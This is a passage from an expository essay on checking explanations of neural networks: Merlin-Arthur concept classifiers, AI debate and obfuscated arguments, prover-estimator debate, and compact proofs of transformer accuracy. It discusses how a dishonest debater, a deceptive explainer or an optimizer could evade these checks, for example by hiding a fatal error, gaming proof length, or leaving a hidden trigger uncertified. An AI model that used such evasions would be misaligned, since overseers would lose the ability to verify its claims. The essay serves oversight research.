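### From pixels to concepts

Patches of pixels are also hard for people to read, and the method works poorly on complex photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore has Merlin and Morgana choose from a list of concepts instead. A separate, fixed network first converts each image into scores for these concepts. For photographs, this network is CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, and the list contains thousands of concepts. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts, and Arthur classifies the image from the scores for those concepts alone.

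They tested the system on five datasets. CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7 contain computer-generated scenes, with classes defined by rules such as "a small cube and a small metal sphere". CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain photographs of 100 and 1,000 kinds of things, and COCOLogic combines photographs with logical rules. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Ordinary image network, accuracy | Pixel version, completeness | Pixel version, soundness | Concept version, completeness | Concept version, soundness |
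|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 |

The concept version works much better on photographs, though the pixel version had a harder task. On CIFAR-100, the pixel version could show Arthur only 32 of 1,024 pixels. Its high soundness there may only reflect how often Arthur answered "Don't know".

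Turan and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation for the method and don't calculate its bound for any of these datasets. They say that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and that their soundness figures hold only against the Morgana they trained.

For ImageNet, the bound would be useless even if Morgana never succeeded. The theorem needs two classes, so one has to compare each class with the other 999 combined. In that comparison, an uninformative feature has a precision of 0.998, because two random images almost always both fall outside the class. If Arthur recognizes 67% of the images in a class, the theorem's lower bound on precision is at most 0.67. The bound is much more useful for CLEVR-Hans3, which has only three classes, and on which Arthur is right almost 99% of the time.

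Training against Morgana also doesn't remove misleading correlations from the data. In one version of CLEVR-Hans3, a property such as the color gray was correlated with one class in the training data but not in the test data. The classifier trained against Morgana was 5.2 points less accurate on test images without this shortcut than on validation images with it. A similar concept-based classifier trained without Morgana lost only 3.7 points. Morgana can only use counterexamples that exist in the data. When 5% of the training images, a few hundred, were free of the shortcut, the classifier trained against Morgana lost 0.7 points and the other lost 2.3.

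### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns the features that Merlin sends to Arthur. Arthur can't use anything else, so its decision is based on those features. But Arthur is a neural network, and the theorem doesn't show how it combines the features or whether they cause what it predicts. In the concept version, the theorem also doesn't guarantee that a score labeled "coffee" measures what a person would call coffee.

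A network that is already in use reads its whole input and has no Merlin. A company could train a Merlin-Arthur classifier to imitate it, but the features would explain the imitation. Many of the explanations discussed earlier don't fit the protocol. "The model is planning to rhyme with 'rabbit'" is a claim about an activation, and no part of the input is evidence that Merlin could select and Arthur could classify.

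### Letting a second explainer object

For existing models, one could keep the idea of an opponent but drop the requirement that explanations consist of input features. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides who is right. One system could claim that unit 7 detects praise, and the other could point to a warm review that has no exclamation marks and doesn't activate the unit. To check this counterexample, the judge would only have to run the network on that review.

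However, a correct verdict in such a debate doesn't guarantee an informative explanation. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the inputs are pairs of numbers. One class includes (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the other includes (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6). Each number shown on its own fits one pair in each class, so it is uninformative about the class. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum that fits the numbers shown. For (3, 4), Merlin shows the 3, which fits (3, 4) and (3, 2), and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4). If Morgana adds the 4, only (3, 4) fits. Morgana can't fool Arthur as long as Merlin's number is also shown.

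In the Merlin-Arthur protocol, Arthur would sometimes see only Morgana's number. A 4 alone fits both (3, 4) and (5, 4), and Arthur would wrongly pick (5, 4). The code works in the debate because Arthur always has Merlin's help.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Explanations of large networks will often be too long for a judge to check in one step. In a recursive debate, one side splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed claim until the judge can check it. A false claim must depend on at least one false smaller claim, so an honest opponent should win by always picking a false one.

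Debate fails if the opponent can't tell which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix and thought the problem might be an important limitation of debate, according to their summary, which TYPE III AUDIO published with a recording of the post.

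Their work includes an example about prime numbers, adapted here. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no divisor in any of 1,000 ranges that together cover everything from 2 to its square root. One of these 1,000 claims is false. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't find its divisors, but neither side knows which range contains one. An opponent who picks a range at random has a 0.1% chance of picking the false claim, and must then repeat this within that range.

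The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument when the opponent insists it contains an error but can't find a specific one. A dishonest opponent could then defeat any long, correct argument by insisting that it contains an error.

Explanations of neural networks seem vulnerable to errors that an opponent can detect but not locate. Suppose an explainer claims that a model has no hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, divides the possible inputs into 1,000 groups, and claims that no group contains a trigger. If one group does contain a trigger, and it is as hard to find as a secret password, an opponent may have good evidence that the overall claim is false but be unable to say which group contains the trigger.

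### Estimating instead of accusing

According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the dishonest debater needs only an efficient strategy, while the honest opponent has to solve a much harder problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to correct this imbalance in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their opponent, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The other side, the prover, has to show that one of these estimates is wrong.

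In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which implies that about one is false. That is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. If the prover can't identify the false claim either, it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. The formal version of this idea is computational indistinguishability, which means that no efficient procedure can tell the true set of answers from a set drawn at random according to the estimates. An honest estimator then needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

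The protocol must also assume that the conclusion is stable under small errors in the estimates. Suppose the 600-digit number really is prime and an honest prover uses the same 1,000 ranges. A dishonest estimator can again give each claim a probability of 99.9%. Each estimate is now only 0.1 percentage points too low, which is too small an error for the prover to expose, but together the errors make a correct conclusion look doubtful. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences. Such an argument exists for prime numbers, because every prime has a short certificate that is easy to check.

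The protocol thus trades some completeness for soundness, because it can't confirm true claims that have no stable argument. Researchers disagreed about how much this work changes. One commenter on the announcement admired the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Another thought the practical value of debate depends mainly on how much the training costs.

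Stability may be a demanding assumption for explanations of networks. An account of how a model usually recognizes praise could still hold despite small errors in many of its parts. But the claim that a model has no hidden trigger is like the claim about 1,000 ranges, because a single exception makes it false. Nobody knows of a short certificate for the absence of triggers that works for ordinary networks.

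## Explanations turned into formal proofs about a network's accuracy

Anyone can prove a network's accuracy on a finite set of inputs by running it on every input and counting the right answers, but finding a short proof is hard. To find short proofs, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. They judge the explanation by the proof's length and by how close b is to the true accuracy.

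### Why a wrong explanation cannot give a false bound

Each proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, which shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy:

C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the network with those weights, for all possible weights

To certify a particular network, one runs C on its weights, and the result is b.

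The explanation determines how C saves work, for example which inputs it handles together and which parts of the network it treats as unimportant. C gives the unimportant parts the most harmful values they could have, rather than just deleting them. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. If the network relies on a part that the explanation labels unimportant, the worst case is very bad and b falls, perhaps to zero. So a wrong explanation can make b uselessly low but never too high, whether it came from a careful researcher, a search or a deceptive model.

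This is soundness in the original, worst-case sense, which neither causal scrubbing nor the Merlin-Arthur bound provides in practice. C computes a bound that holds even in the worst case, which an adversarial search like VPD's can miss.

Gross and colleagues proved Q on paper, so a mistake in the proof could make the bound false. Q could instead be written in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step. This would be essential if an untrusted model had written Q. The theorems also assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to account for the rounding but left this for later work.

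### Finding the largest of four numbers

The experiments used 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The networks started training from different random values and reached an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Each network's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. If the input is 50, 47, 45 and 48, the 50 gets about 90% of the attention, and the network outputs 50.

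Checking every input means running the network on 64^4 sequences, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes 2^47 arithmetic operations. That is manageable, but sequences of twenty numbers instead of four would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

A much shorter proof needs only the claim that the network gets the answer by attending to a single number and everything else is error. For example, there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences whose largest number is 50, whose last number is 40, and in which exactly two of the first three numbers are below 50. The head's output is an average weighted by attention, so two different smaller numbers can't do more harm together than two copies of the more harmful one. The program therefore tests two copies of each of the 50 smaller numbers, always in the worst order. If 45 of them pass, the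 network must be right on all 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences made from those 45. The program counts the other 1,425 as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

This leaves about 180,000 cases, and the program reuses so many intermediate results that the proof takes 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than checking every input. The certified accuracy falls to 95.3%. The same program would certify a lower accuracy for a network that relied heavily on the order of the numbers, even if that network never made a mistake.

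Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind. The shorter ones use more facts about the mechanism, for example that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, and the next part explains its last column.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
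| Test one smaller number at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Also use the cheapest limit on the approximation error | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The last two proofs would reduce computation on networks with a larger vocabulary. With only 64 possible numbers, they give weaker bounds for about the same amount of computation.

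The second proof is the most useful for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues applied their strategies to 604 more networks, trained on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, the second proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Nobody could compute the true accuracy exactly at that length, but sampling put it at about 99.5%.

### Does a shorter proof contain more understanding?

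Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions, the values that the explanation leaves for the program to compute. Checking every input leaves 64 output scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 values. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values to compute, which they call a suggestive correlation. Part of the correlation is probably built into the measure, since computing each value takes operations, which lengthen the proof.

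Comparing different networks under the same proof strategy gives more independent evidence, and it suggests that a more faithful explanation gives a better bound for a proof of the same length. Several strategies approximate the table of attention scores by a single pattern that rises with the size of the number. The more closely a network's real scores followed this pattern, the tighter its bound tended to be. For the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

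Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds, because they simplified the network more. A tighter bound therefore indicates a better explanation only among proofs of similar length.

### What the proof certifies

Running the network on every input gives the best possible bound on its accuracy but doesn't explain how the network works. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation. Running a nearly perfect network on half of the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least about 50%. A proof is evidence of insight only if it gives a better bound than this kind of partial checking does with the same amount of computation, as the 95.3% proof clearly does.

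Even then, the theorem is only about accuracy. It doesn't include an explanation such as "the network attends to the largest number and copies it", so an explainer could attach a false explanation to a valid proof. To learn which facts about the network the bound depends on, a reader has to study the program, and those facts may be less interesting than the explanation. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their longer proofs contain hardly any account of what the model does beyond attending to the largest number.

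An average can also hide rare failures. With a certified accuracy of 95.3%, the network might still be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a hidden trigger could be among them. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross said that the method can be adapted to this concern. The program already handles inputs in separate groups, so one can give more weight to the dangerous ones, though the bound may then be much worse. Someone also has to define the dangerous behavior mathematically. This is easy if the behavior is giving the wrong maximum, but nobody has such a definition for deception.

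### Searching for short proofs

Gross told Filan that one reason to want proofs is to give a powerful optimizer "a solid target that it can't Goodhart against". He contrasted them with OpenAI's automatic neuron descriptions, which are hard to grade. He is right about the bound, because no amount of search can raise b above the true accuracy. It is less certain that a short proof also provides insight.

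The length of a proof doesn't include the work of finding it. Some of the short proofs use a table that lists how far the other numbers must be below the largest one for the network to be reliably right. Computing this table in the obvious way takes longer than checking every input, but the proof only has to store and verify it. A search could likewise use a huge amount of computation to find a list of numbers that makes the proof short but means nothing to a reader.

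An automated search also doesn't need to explain more than the proof requires. Gross and colleagues noticed that the main pattern in the attention scores rises almost in a straight line. The proof works without this fact, so they say one can't expect an automated search to report it.

The paper estimates a proof's length by counting the operations of C and ignoring Q, which is reasonable when people write a general argument of a few pages. But this would leave another loophole, because an optimizer could write a program C that recognizes one particular network and immediately returns 99.92%. C would then take almost no time, while Q would have to contain the entire check of 16.8 million sequences. Counting Q's length as well closes this loophole.

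Gross thinks that finding a reasonably sized proof requires understanding the network. Even if that is true of whatever finds the proof, the understanding may not be in a form that people can use. In this experiment, the researchers understood the networks before they wrote the proofs, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Small errors that add up

The weak bounds in the shortest proofs come mostly from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The network multiplies four matrices to produce a 64-by-64 table of attention scores. One pattern accounts for nearly all of the table, and the rest looks random. Gross told Filan that he thinks the network would perform better without this remainder.

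The proof still has to put an upper limit on the harm the leftovers could do. Multiplying the four matrices would show that they do little, but that calculation is too long for the shortest proofs. These proofs instead limit the leftovers in each matrix separately and assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The table shows the effect in one network. The error is the largest amount by which the leftovers could change the difference between two attention scores. For comparison, raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7.

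| Method | Largest possible error | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of the matrices, then take the worst case | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Take the worst case at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

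With the last method, the proof has to allow for errors larger than any real difference between two numbers from 0 to 63. Just switching from the second method to the fourth lowers this network's certified accuracy from 64% to 29%.

The method has excellent soundness but poor completeness. Although the explanation is about as accurate as one could hope for and the network is almost perfect, the proof guarantees an accuracy of only 29%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, better explanations would not solve the problem.

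The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, considers proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to proving that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Everyone expects this to be true, because the digits seem to follow no pattern, but nobody has proved it. ARC would accept this kind of reasoning about networks. Its heuristic explanations treat anything unexplained as random, and give a best estimate instead of a guaranteed minimum. For the networks that find the largest number, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

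ARC grades such explanations by their total surprise, measured in bits. Its example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, the 256 identical outputs are 256 bits of surprise. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit but reduces the surprise of the outputs to about 106 bits. Pointing out that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other adds 23 bits in total but reduces the surprise of the outputs to zero, since one of two opposites is always true. The score combines the roles of proof length and tightness in a single number, which ARC hopes to minimize by gradient descent.

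Heuristic estimates lack the soundness of formal proofs. They can change whenever someone points out more structure, so a dishonest explainer could mention a component that helps the network and omit another that cancels it. ARC hopes that a sufficiently thorough search for structure will make the estimates reliable, but trusting them would then require trusting the search.

Gross was more optimistic about proofs in the 2025 interview and said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling them. He was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. This would not work for noise from parts that do something useful elsewhere. Those parts would have to be rearranged so that a proof could bound their overlap with little computation. With either change, the proof would be about a modified network.

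### Attempts on larger networks

People had to write all these proofs by hand for one architecture and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features trained to reconstruct a network's activations at many layers at once. The proof first calculates how well the network would do if the crosscoder were perfect. It then limits the difference between the crosscoder and the real network, layer by layer:

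error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds 0.1 of new error, an initial error of 0.1 could grow to 12.1 after four layers.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the simplest version of the proof tracks only the strongest feature. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total feature input. A penalty during crosscoder training raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction loss by about 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

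Despite these gains, the bounds are informative only within a single MLP layer. For the whole model they are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing useful. If the proof gave a useful bound for the whole model, training the crosscoder to reduce the error terms would be safe, because the resulting bound would still be true. Without such a bound, the penalty on those terms is another proxy that training can optimize.

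The same work describes a follow-up by Wu and colleagues (2025) on networks that learn group operations, a family of algebra problems. In that study, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length, which supports the original finding on a second task.

Other researchers try to prove claims about the mechanism itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with guarantees that cover ranges of inputs and of replacement values for the rest of the network. These guarantees are closer to what a reader of a circuit wants to know than a bound on accuracy is. A pruned circuit that works only with one particular replacement should fail such a test. The guarantees depend on general-purpose software for verifying neural networks, which is still limited for state-of-the-art models.
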